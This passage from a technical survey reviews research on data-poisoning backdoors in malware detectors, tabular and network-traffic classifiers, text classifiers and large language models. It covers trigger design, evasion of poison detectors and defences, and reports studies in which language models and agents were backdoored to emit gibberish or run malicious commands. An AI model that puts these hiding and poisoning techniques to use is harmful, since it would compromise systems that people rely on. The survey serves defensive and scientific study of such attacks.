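Unlike Severi and colleagues, Tian and colleagues attacked an Android detector that used selected features. They started with more than 2.3 million yes-or-no features from 275,000 apps, kept 1,507 using L1 regularisation, and trained a neural network on those. A 16-feature trigger had no effect without poisoning, but with 10 poisoned apps among the 120,000 harmless ones in the training set, detection of malware carrying the trigger fell to about 5%.

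Feature selection didn't prevent the backdoor here. However, the attacker chose the trigger from features that remained after selection, and a model with 1,507 features still gives an attacker many features to choose from. The result is weak evidence about whether a backdoor would work on a detector reduced to a few dozen features.

Tian and colleagues also tried triggers made from new features that no clean app had, such as invented network addresses. This gave the attacker unused dimensions in a detector trained on all 2.3 million features. When they put both kinds of trigger in the same unusual apps, the new features worked about as well as rare existing ones, so a feature doesn't have to be completely unused to make a good trigger.

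L1 selection on the poisoned data kept only some of the new features, and adding more poisoned apps didn't clearly help. When they gave different apps different subsets of the trigger, selection kept 14 of the 16 new features and detection fell to 0.3%. With a less careful choice of apps, it kept about 7 and detection fell only to 26%. Severi and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that small amounts of poison can affect LASSO, another selection method that uses an L1 penalty.

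### Removing the empty ranges

As a defence, Tian and colleagues compressed the ranges of the EMBER features. They replaced extreme values with less extreme ones and merged any part of a range that held less than 8% of the files with a neighbouring part. The detector still classified 99.2% of clean files correctly, but it wrongly flagged 0.74% of harmless programs, up from 0.48%.

After compression, small numbers of poisoned programs no longer created a backdoor. The detector still caught 41% of triggered malware with 2,000 poisoned programs, whereas 30 had been enough to defeat the original detector. This supports the view that spare room matters more than the number of features. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, however, because compression may also have effectively removed some features. The rule for extreme values makes a feature constant if the middle half of its values are identical.

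The Android features are yes-or-no values with no ranges to compress, so Tian and colleagues instead dropped those that appeared in fewer than 1% of apps. This left 968 features and barely affected clean accuracy, but 300 poisoned apps still cut detection to 4%. Stricter cut-offs, which left as few as 78 features, generally lowered clean accuracy without improving protection. With 78 features, a 16-feature trigger covers a fifth of the input, and Tian and colleagues don't report how well such a trigger hides malware from an unpoisoned detector. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that discarding rare features is enough to stop an attacker who can choose among the remaining ones.

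### Finding poison in a reduced space

Reducing the number of features can also help a defender find the poisoned files. Severi and colleagues tried Isolation Forest, an outlier detector that repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after only a few splits.

The method found all 6,000 poisoned programs for both types of independent trigger when it used 32 of the most important features. On the tree model's training data, it also removed about 11,000 of the roughly 300,000 harmless programs. After retraining, the detector caught 99% of malware containing the trigger. When the method used all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs.

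The share of random splits that use a trigger feature may explain this. If ten of the 32 features belong to the trigger, nearly a third of the splits use one of them. With ten among 2,351, only 0.4% do, so ordinary differences between programs hide the trigger. The company can look for poison using only the 32 features and still train its detector on all 2,351, so this defence doesn't require a less accurate model.

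Isolation Forest largely missed combined triggers. It found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned programs in the tree model's training data, because many real programs share the trigger's values. It also found none of the poisoned files that Tian and colleagues planted in their original datasets, although they don't mention reducing the features first. After they compressed the EMBER features, Isolation Forest found 1,862 of 2,000 poisoned programs but also removed about 206,000 harmless ones. A defender who checks only important features may also miss Tian and colleagues' triggers, because they choose features for their empty ranges rather than their importance.

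*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that also works on combined triggers. It groups the harmless programs by their 16 most important features and assumes that the largest group is clean. It then trains a model on that group and all the malware, gradually adds the groups the model fits best, and discards groups that look suspicious. With 4% of the training data poisoned, the defence cut the success rate of combined triggers on LightGBM from 49% to 1.5%, and that of independent triggers from 99% to 7%. The resulting detector wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless programs, which may be too many for a commercial product. An attacker could also mix important and unimportant features to keep the poisoned programs from forming a group, though this would probably weaken the backdoor.

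A more recent comparison suggests that an attacker can avoid Isolation Forest without losing much success. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) fixed the trigger's features and varied only their values. They attacked LightGBM at a poisoning rate of 1% on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER, with 17 and 19 alterable features respectively. The table gives their results for poisoning harmless programs that resembled malware. "Found" is the share of poisoned programs that Isolation Forest detected using 32 features.

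| Values in the trigger | Attack success, 2018 | Found, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Combined trigger | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Weak evidence for either class, but found together in real files | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| High but not extreme (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

The choice of programs to poison mattered just as much. When Utomo and colleagues poisoned random harmless programs instead, these four triggers succeeded 7% to 16% of the time on the 2024 data and 29% to 78% on the 2018 data. They changed only feature vectors, so the same triggers might be less effective in working programs.

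## Tables with a few dozen columns

A table of loan applicants or census records may have only ten to a hundred columns, and usually each one carries more information than a dark corner pixel does in an image. Backdoors can still work on such tables, often by changing a single column. It is harder to tell how much of the success comes from poisoning, since a large change to one column can also alter an unpoisoned model's prediction.

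### Changing one column

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, attacked models trained on four real tables and an artificial one:

| Table | Rows | Columns | Classes | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 581,000 | 54 | 7 | 94–96% |
| Higgs (particle collisions) | 11 million | 28 | 2 | 76–79% |
| Loans | 589,000 | 68 | 2 | 66–67% |
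| Sky survey | 100,000 | 41 | 3 | 98–99% |
| Artificial | 100,000 | 10 | 2 | – |

Pleiter and colleagues mainly targeted TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks that learn which columns to attend to. They also tested XGBoost, a tree model similar to LightGBM, and DeepFM, another neural network.

The simplest attack set one numerical column to a value beyond its normal range in some rows and labelled those rows as the target class. At a poisoning rate of 3%, even the least suitable column gave a success rate near 100% in all but one case. With a better column, the attack sometimes needed a twentieth as many poisoned rows or fewer. TabNet learned a backdoor from 37 poisoned rows in the forest table. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in most experiments.

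The clean-label attack was harder to carry out. It needed about 121 poisoned rows on TabNet instead of 37, and it fell short against SAINT on the forest and sky tables.

Tree models, a common choice for tables, were no safer. Attacks on XGBoost reached 100% success at very low poisoning rates in most tests, although the clean-label attack on the forest table reached at most 83%.

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) reports results for boosted trees on smaller tables and includes, as a control, how often an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer to triggered rows. On two tables with 16 columns each, unpoisoned models gave that answer 1% and 4% of the time, while poisoned models gave it 100% of the time. Clean accuracy stayed at 94% and 96%. Removing the poisoned rows' influence from the models reduced the attack's success rate to 3% and 6%. Sixteen columns are therefore enough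 for a backdoor, though not necessarily one with a small trigger. On the forest table, the unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time, so the 100% success rate there overstates the effect of poisoning.

Some newer models, called *tabular foundation models*, are trained on other tables in advance. They don't train on the user's table, but read its labelled rows whenever they make a prediction. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) put 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 rows of network traffic data, using tables with 75 and 114 columns. Two such models then classified 96% to 100% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as harmless. The trigger set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average, which would be easy to spot.

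### Values inside and outside the normal range

For a column with minimum $a$ and maximum $b$, Pleiter and colleagues used the out-of-range value

$$b + 0.1\,(b-a)$$

If ages in a table run from 17 to 90, for example, the trigger is an age of 97.3. A simple range check would catch it. A column of categories, such as occupations, may not accept an out-of-range value. Pleiter and colleagues therefore use this attack to measure how vulnerable the models are and propose a less conspicuous attack for practical use.

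The in-range trigger set the three most important columns to their most common values. Each value is common on its own, but no clean row had all three. The model had to learn to respond to the combination but not to any single value, so the attack needed more poison, up to 3% of the rows. Even at that rate, success against SAINT on the sky table averaged only 90%. When the attackers used each column's lowest value instead, 0.4% was enough in almost every case, probably because the lowest values rarely occur together.

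The in-range result for the Higgs table is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the trigger made even the clean model predict the target class in most cases.

### Important and unimportant columns

At poisoning rates above 3%, the choice of column hardly mattered. At lower rates it matters more, but the evidence on which columns work best is mixed. Pleiter and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues had found unimportant columns more effective, but only on the loan table. In their own tests on that table, less important columns also often worked better against SAINT and FT-Transformer. Important columns worked better on the Higgs and artificial tables, and there was no clear pattern on the others.

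The artificial table gives the cleanest comparison because its columns have similar distributions and differ only in importance. In the real tables, columns with tightly clustered values made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values. The formula for out-of-range values helps explain this. If a column's values are spread evenly, the trigger is only about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. If nearly all the values are close together and a few outliers stretch the range, the trigger can be dozens of standard deviations away. This fits the statistical results in which a trigger of a given length works best where clean data varies least.

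Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, found a clearer advantage in building the trigger from important columns. They attacked detectors of malicious network traffic that used about thirty columns of statistics, such as the number of packets sent in a 30-second window. Their trigger used the eight most important columns, chosen by importance as in the attacks on malware detectors. Against boosted trees, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 95% of the time at 1%. Triggers built from eight random columns did worse on average.

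In this clean-label attack, the experimenters inserted connections taken from malicious traffic into harmless traffic. Such a trigger shouldn't make traffic look harmless by itself, so the attack's success probably comes from a backdoor.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich et al., 2026) tested single-column triggers on a neural network, using a table with more than 80 columns. Triggers in columns that record the time between packets had high success rates with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned. Triggers in columns that record packets per second needed much more poisoned data.

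### A trigger spread over the whole row

Pleiter and colleagues changed at most three columns, all of them numerical. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed a trigger that can change any column, including categories such as occupation. They first convert each category to a number:

$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

Here $c$ is the number of rows with that category and $c_{\max}$ is the number with the most common category. If three occupations occur 50, 30 and 20 times, they become 0, 0.41 and 0.61. Small offsets separate equally common categories.

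The attacker then trains a model on clean data and searches for one set of changes that moves rows of other classes towards the target class $t$. The search minimises the average of

$$-\log f_t(\hat x) + \beta\,\|\hat x - m\|_1 + \lambda\,\|\hat x - m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat x$ is a changed row, $f_t(\hat x)$ is the probability that the clean model gives to the target class, and $m$ contains the most common value in each column. The last two terms penalise unusual values. The attacker keeps every value within its column's range and rounds the converted categories to real ones.

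Tajalli and colleagues compared this trigger with two others on a census table of 12 columns and a bank marketing table of 15. One used three common values, as in the in-range attack of Pleiter and colleagues. The other used random in-range values in about 8% of the columns, which would be a single column in tables this small. These are the success rates at a poisoning rate of 2%:

| Table | Trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
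|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Three common values | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Census | Random values | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Census | CatBack | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank | Three common values | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank | Random values | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank | CatBack | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

On three larger tables with 28 to 54 columns, all three triggers succeeded at least 93% of the time. The trigger made of common values may have failed on the census table because many unpoisoned rows contain the same combination of values, and the model can't treat it as a trigger without misclassifying those rows. Most people in the table have no capital gains, for instance.

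The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model. Tajalli and colleagues used TabNet to design the trigger for an attack on XGBoost. They also poisoned data for Google's Vertex AI, which trains models automatically. That attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

These figures may greatly overstate the effect of poisoning. The first term of the search formula rewards changes that fool an unpoisoned model, and Tajalli and colleagues don't report how often the finished trigger fools such a model. The random trigger has a similar problem. If its column were capital gains, the trigger would usually give people a large gain, and an unpoisoned model would probably classify them as high earners, the target class.

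One defence test suggests that poisoning does matter. *Fine-Pruning* removes neurons from a trained network and then briefly retrains it on clean data. Afterwards, the trigger's success rate against FT-Transformer was only 25% on the census table, 23% on the bank table and 0.15% on a table of credit card payments, while clean accuracy was still 85%, 81% and 99.95%. A trigger that could fool clean models without poisoning should have kept working. Against SAINT, the trigger still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on these tables, either because the backdoor survived or because the trigger didn't need one.

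Other defences did badly against CatBack:

- Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned rows in the census table.
- DBSCAN, which looks for points outside dense clusters, found 94 of them but also flagged more than half of the honest rows.
- Spectral Signatures, applied to the networks' internal activations, failed in more than three quarters of the tests.
- Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, two methods for detecting backdoors in trained models, found nothing.

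Spectral Signatures had worked better for Pleiter and colleagues, who used simpler triggers. It mostly failed once they switched to triggers that used the values most common in the target class.

### How so few columns can hold a backdoor

A table with few columns still has a huge number of possible rows. If each of the 12 census columns had ten possible values, there would be a trillion combinations, and the table's 32,561 rows could cover only a tiny fraction of them. A decision tree can isolate an unused combination with a few splits, much like the flexible classifier in Manoj and Blum's one-dimensional example.

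A linear model can't do this, and none of these experiments used one. The closest to a test of a linear model is Peinemann and colleagues' attack on Spambase, which has 57 columns.

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues showed in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) that even a single column can have room for a backdoor. They used network traffic, where each packet has a "time to live" number that is normally the same throughout a connection. In a table of more than 2 million connections, it varied within only 7. They changed this number by one in the first packet of malicious connections, which is too small a change for a range check to catch. After training on poisoned data, a random forest and a neural network classified at least 99.8% of these connections as harmless.

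They then removed the backdoor from the random forest by deleting leaves, the end points of its trees, starting with those that clean data reached least often. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves deleted. The backdoor was apparently in parts of the trees that clean data rarely reached. On a second table, where the number varied within 965 connections, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after the same pruning.

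Bachl and colleagues point out that their attack needs columns based on the time to live, and they advise against giving a model every available column, but they didn't retrain the models without those columns. The other studies don't test models that keep only their most useful columns either. Selecting the most useful columns using clean data would probably remove a column that almost never varies. It would be less likely to stop triggers that use the most important columns, such as the in-range triggers of Pleiter and colleagues.

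Some evidence suggests that compressing the features weakens the attack. When Severi and colleagues used an autoencoder to produce the features for a neural network, the attack succeeded 7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with roughly 70% on the original statistics. At a poisoning rate of 10%, success rose to 63%. Compression may not explain the whole difference, because the autoencoder also received the traffic in a different form, blocks of 100 connections.

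### Visible changes and changed labels

In a table with 12 columns, each column is a twelfth of the model's input about a person, and changing one can change the correct answer. An applicant with twice the income may be a better credit risk, so a model that approves the loan hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In the forest table, a high elevation alone made a clean model predict one particular forest type, and that prediction may well be correct.

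Spelter and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find the trigger in a poisoned model. For each column, they looked for the smallest change that made the model accept at least 80% of malicious connections as harmless. The poisoned column ranked 21st because smaller changes to 20 other columns had the same effect. They had to compare the model with a clean one to identify the poisoned column.

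It is also hard to measure how well a trigger is hidden. For images, researchers can measure the distance between the original and altered pixels, but Pleiter and colleagues and Tajalli and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure for tables. Columns have different units, and values that are plausible separately can be implausible together, such as an age of 17 and a doctorate. Tajalli and colleagues suggest combining a measure of how similar each value is to the original with a measure of whether the relationships between columns still hold. They don't give a formula, because these relationships differ from table to table.

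Severi and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The distance between harmless traffic in the test set and harmless traffic in the training set was 0.24, and the poisoned training data was closer than that to the clean training data. This test is lenient because an attacker who changes 1% of the values in a column can't push the distance above 0.1, however strange the new values are.

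## Text models that read every token

Trigger-based poisoning works on text models that receive the whole text. Researchers have planted backdoors in recurrent networks, BERT and language models with billions of parameters, often using a few hundred poisoned examples or fewer. But these models take in far more numbers than a filter that keeps 500 word counts, so these results don't show that the attack would work on such a filter.

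### A trigger sentence in film reviews

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes an early test on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, updating a running memory. The model learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 10,000 training reviews of fewer than 500 words each.

The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", or a longer version with 10 or 15 words. Dai and Chen inserted it at random positions in 50 to 500 negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. They then added the trigger to 300 negative test reviews. The table shows how many of these the network classified as positive, averaged over five runs.

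| Poisoning rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5% without poisoning and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. An unpoisoned network that gets about 15% of reviews wrong would presumably have classified some triggered reviews as positive anyway, but far fewer than 95% of them. The network also had to recognise the trigger sentence anywhere in a review, whereas the patches on MNIST digits always appeared in the same corner.

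### Why a short text is a high-dimensional input

A neural network turns a review into a long list of numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data. Dai and Chen used embeddings of 100 numbers, so a 500-word review became 50,000 numbers, a third as many as in an ImageNet photo and more than 60 times as many as in an MNIST digit. BERT uses 768 numbers per token, or about 15,000 for a 20-token sentence.

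Most possible word sequences never appear in the training data. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ different five-word sequences, and 10,000 reviews of 500 words contain at most 5 million of them. An attacker can easily find a natural sentence that no clean review contains, and the network can learn a special response to that sentence without changing its answers on clean reviews.

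Counting words leaves much less room for a distinctive trigger. In a bag of words, "I watched this 3D movie" adds one to each of five counts, and most of the five words are common in film reviews. The trigger loses the word order that made it distinctive even before the filter's owner discards any words.

The LSTM also compresses the text. Its last layers receive only the final contents of its memory, which are 128 numbers for each reading direction. But training on the poisoned reviews determines what the network keeps in memory, so it can learn to keep the trigger, much as the autoencoder of Kreza and colleagues could adapt to patches on digits. A word list that the owner fixed in advance can't adapt this way.

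### Spreading the trigger over ordinary words

An identical sentence in 100 reviews is easy to find once someone looks for it. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) is a clean-label attack that instead spreads the signal over many common words, such as "just", "really", "even" and "film".

A language model first proposes words that would fit naturally into sentences of the target class. The attack then repeatedly picks the word whose correlation with the target class it can raise the most, measured by the $z$-score that He and colleagues used for planted correlations. To use the backdoor, the attacker works as many of the chosen words as possible into a new sentence, limiting the number of changes to 35% of the sentence's word count.

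Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for BERT and compared the attack with two other clean-label triggers, a rare sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

| Task | Training sentences | BITE | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 17.0% |
| Hate speech | 7,703 | 79.1% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 3,257 | 47.6% | 33.2% | 20.8% |

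BITE also beat the other two triggers on a fourth task, sorting questions by type. Clean accuracy barely changed on any task. These success rates are well below Dai and Chen's, but the attack used correct labels and altered only about 70 of the film review sentences. At a poisoning rate of 5%, success on film reviews rose only to 66%, and deleting the words most strongly correlated with a label cut it to 57%. The attacker also needs word statistics for the whole training set. When the attacker had access only to the sentences they contributed, success on film reviews at the 1% rate fell to 32%.

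Poisoning may not account for all of this success. The comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model, and the attack strengthens correlations that already exist in clean data, so the added words might push some sentences towards the target class even without poisoning. Human raters also gave the altered film review sentences only 0.78 out of 1 for keeping their original label, so the model's answer may have been right in some of the attacks counted as successful.

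BITE's signal doesn't depend on word order, so a model that only counts words could in principle learn it. Gupta and colleagues tested only versions of BERT.

### Hidden marks in text and in images

An attacker can change every pixel of a photo by a barely visible amount, as Chen and colleagues did with their cartoon cat. Text has no equivalent because it is discrete. A sentence either contains a word or it doesn't, so a reader can see every change.

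This also makes it harder to search for effective poison. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel should change to strengthen the attack and adjust the pixels slightly in that direction. In text, the same calculation usually leads to a point in the embedding space that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker has to replace a whole word with another that lies in roughly the right direction and repeat the calculation.

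In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a search of this kind to create poisoned examples that never mention the trigger. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on about 67,000 labelled extracts from film reviews. They wanted the model to treat any mention of the film "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. When 50 poisoned examples contained the title, the attack succeeded on all 100 negative test sentences. With 50 examples that shared no tokens with the title, it succeeded on 49 of the 100. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

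The owner of such a dataset can't find the poison by searching for the trigger. But the hidden examples were barely grammatical (one begins "j flows brilliantly"), and simple checks for odd text could find about half of them. Finding 90% of them required inspecting a large part of the dataset. The attack was weaker when the model had to write text rather than classify it. After a language model was fine-tuned on dialogue data with 150 hidden examples, nearly 20% of its comments about the iPhone were negative.

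Concealed poisoning relies on a neural network using the same weights for different sentences. Training on one sentence therefore changes how the network processes others, including those that mention James Bond. In a linear filter that counts words, an email without the word "Bond" can affect that word's weight only indirectly, by changing the weights of words that appear alongside "Bond" in other emails. The attack would probably be much weaker against such a filter.

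*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025, revised January 2026) hides the signal in fluent sentences. Its search penalises odd phrasing and words that resemble the trigger, and favours sentences that each carry a strong signal. The paper tests the method on models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, using 50 poisoned examples and triggers such as the names of film characters. The table shows the range of results across 20 combinations of model, task and trigger. The last column gives attack success after a set of filters removed suspicious examples from the training data.

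| Poisoned examples | Attack success, no filters | Attack success, with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the trigger | 90% to over 99% | 0% to 48% |
| Hidden, method of Wallace and colleagues | 39% to 87% | 5% to 57% |
| Hidden, *SteganoBackdoor* | 79% to over 99% | 57% to over 99% |

Hidden marks in text have thus become much harder to filter out in five years. Xue and colleagues still consider them fundamentally harder to make than hidden marks in images. Their own marks work only on models that split text into tokens the way the attacker expected, so the attacker has to know or guess which tokenizer the victim uses.

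### The study of 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that AISI describes, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough. AISI ran it with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. At the time, it was the largest study of poisoning in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web.

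The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after it. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used 20 tokens of training data per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

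They measured the effect using *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict. On 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a clear success. The attack failed for every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

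In the main runs, larger models also had more clean data, so either factor could have hidden the effect of the other. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. Anthropic's published charts show the 600-million-parameter model starting to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean data.

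The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in several smaller experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

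Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and it is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. When they kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. Anthropic adds that attackers may find it harder to get their chosen documents into a company's training data than to write them.

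### Does the theory explain the constant number?

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees a backdoor doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. The tests that varied only the clean data are consistent with this. A plausible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones, much as in a linear model when the trigger lies along a direction the clean data doesn't use.

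However, the theorem doesn't explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model in the experiment. The number of poisoned examples it gives grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks usually grows with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension equaled the number of parameters, the formula for 95% attack success would give about 12 billion poisoned examples for the smallest model, as many as there are tokens in its training data, and more than 20 times that number for the largest.

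Manoj and Blum also assume two labels and a learner that makes no errors on its training set. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and never predicts its training text perfectly, so the match between theorem and experiment is only suggestive.

The result on language models prompted Seddik and Seddik's work on trigger strength. The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest. By Seddik and Seddik's formulas, a linear model would need a trigger about 4.7 times as strong to offset that drop, and a neuron that learns its own features would need one about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Learning features can explain why extra clean data protects a neural network less than a linear model, but not why the extra data seems to give no protection.

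The share of poisoned data does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the length of training. Extra clean data lowers $\varepsilon$ and so reduces this damage. Halder and colleagues didn't measure backdoors, which can work without making the model noticeably worse at predicting clean text.

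### Later tests and exceptions

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share, but the number needed is not always 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to run an extra, malicious command when the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors were common from about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much narrower test than the one on Llama.

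Clean data still helped keep backdoors hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An attacker who adds too much poison is therefore likely to produce a model that misbehaves on ordinary requests, which its owner would probably notice.

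Simpler backdoors can need far fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion.

A harder behaviour needed much more poison in pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a malicious program. The two triggers were any file path containing the word "anthropic" and a string of rare punctuation marks. The table shows results with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious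 command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned models never issued the command. The file path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a fixed string.

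Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. They measured this in a single training run, after three further stages of training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested their main models straight after pretraining, so the two results are not directly comparable.

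Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and well on most larger ones, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at four sizes from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 billion and 70 billion.

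The evidence on whether poison survives later training is also mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, clean training after pretraining left most of the backdoor intact. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied triggerless poison that made models favour one name over another. Before instruction tuning, the effect was about equally strong in models of different sizes. Afterwards, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A general preference may be easier to remove than a backdoor because it affects answers to ordinary prompts, whereas clean training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

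## Text classifiers that count words and keep only some

A classifier that counts words and keeps only some of them can discard a trigger before training starts, depending on how its owner chooses the words. A list drawn from trusted texts excludes any word that doesn't appear in them, while a list chosen using the labels of poisoned texts tends to include the trigger. Much of this has to be calculated because researchers have rarely tested triggers on word counts.

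For example, a classifier might learn from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews. An attacker adds reviews labeled "positive" that contain the word "cobalt", which appears in no clean review.

### Steps that ignore the labels

If the owner takes the vocabulary from older, trusted reviews, "cobalt" isn't in it, and poisoned reviews can't add it. The attacker has to build the trigger from words already in the vocabulary.

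Many pipelines drop words that appear in fewer than a set number of texts. If the minimum is five, an attacker needs five poisoned reviews to keep the trigger word, so this step mostly removes typing errors. It is a bigger obstacle if the minimum is a share of the dataset, since 0.1% of a million reviews is 1,000. Li, Mekala and colleagues note in *BFClass* (2021) that many text classifiers instead replace every rare word with the same placeholder, which also erases a rare trigger.

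*Feature hashing*, the method behind most of the EMBER malware features, needs no vocabulary. The classifier receives one count per hash bucket, so no word is dropped, but words can share a bucket. With 262,144 buckets and 20,000 words, "cobalt" has about a 7% chance of sharing its bucket with another word. With 500 buckets, each one holds 40 words on average. Suppose 1,500 clean reviews of each class contain a word from the same bucket as "cobalt". Adding 100 poisoned reviews labeled positive raises the positive share of reviews with a word in that bucket only from 50% to 52%, so the classifier learns little about the trigger.

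Severi and colleagues considered hashed features in malware too hard to manipulate. Manipulating them is easier in text, because the attacker only has to add the trigger word, and almost any uncrowded bucket will work.

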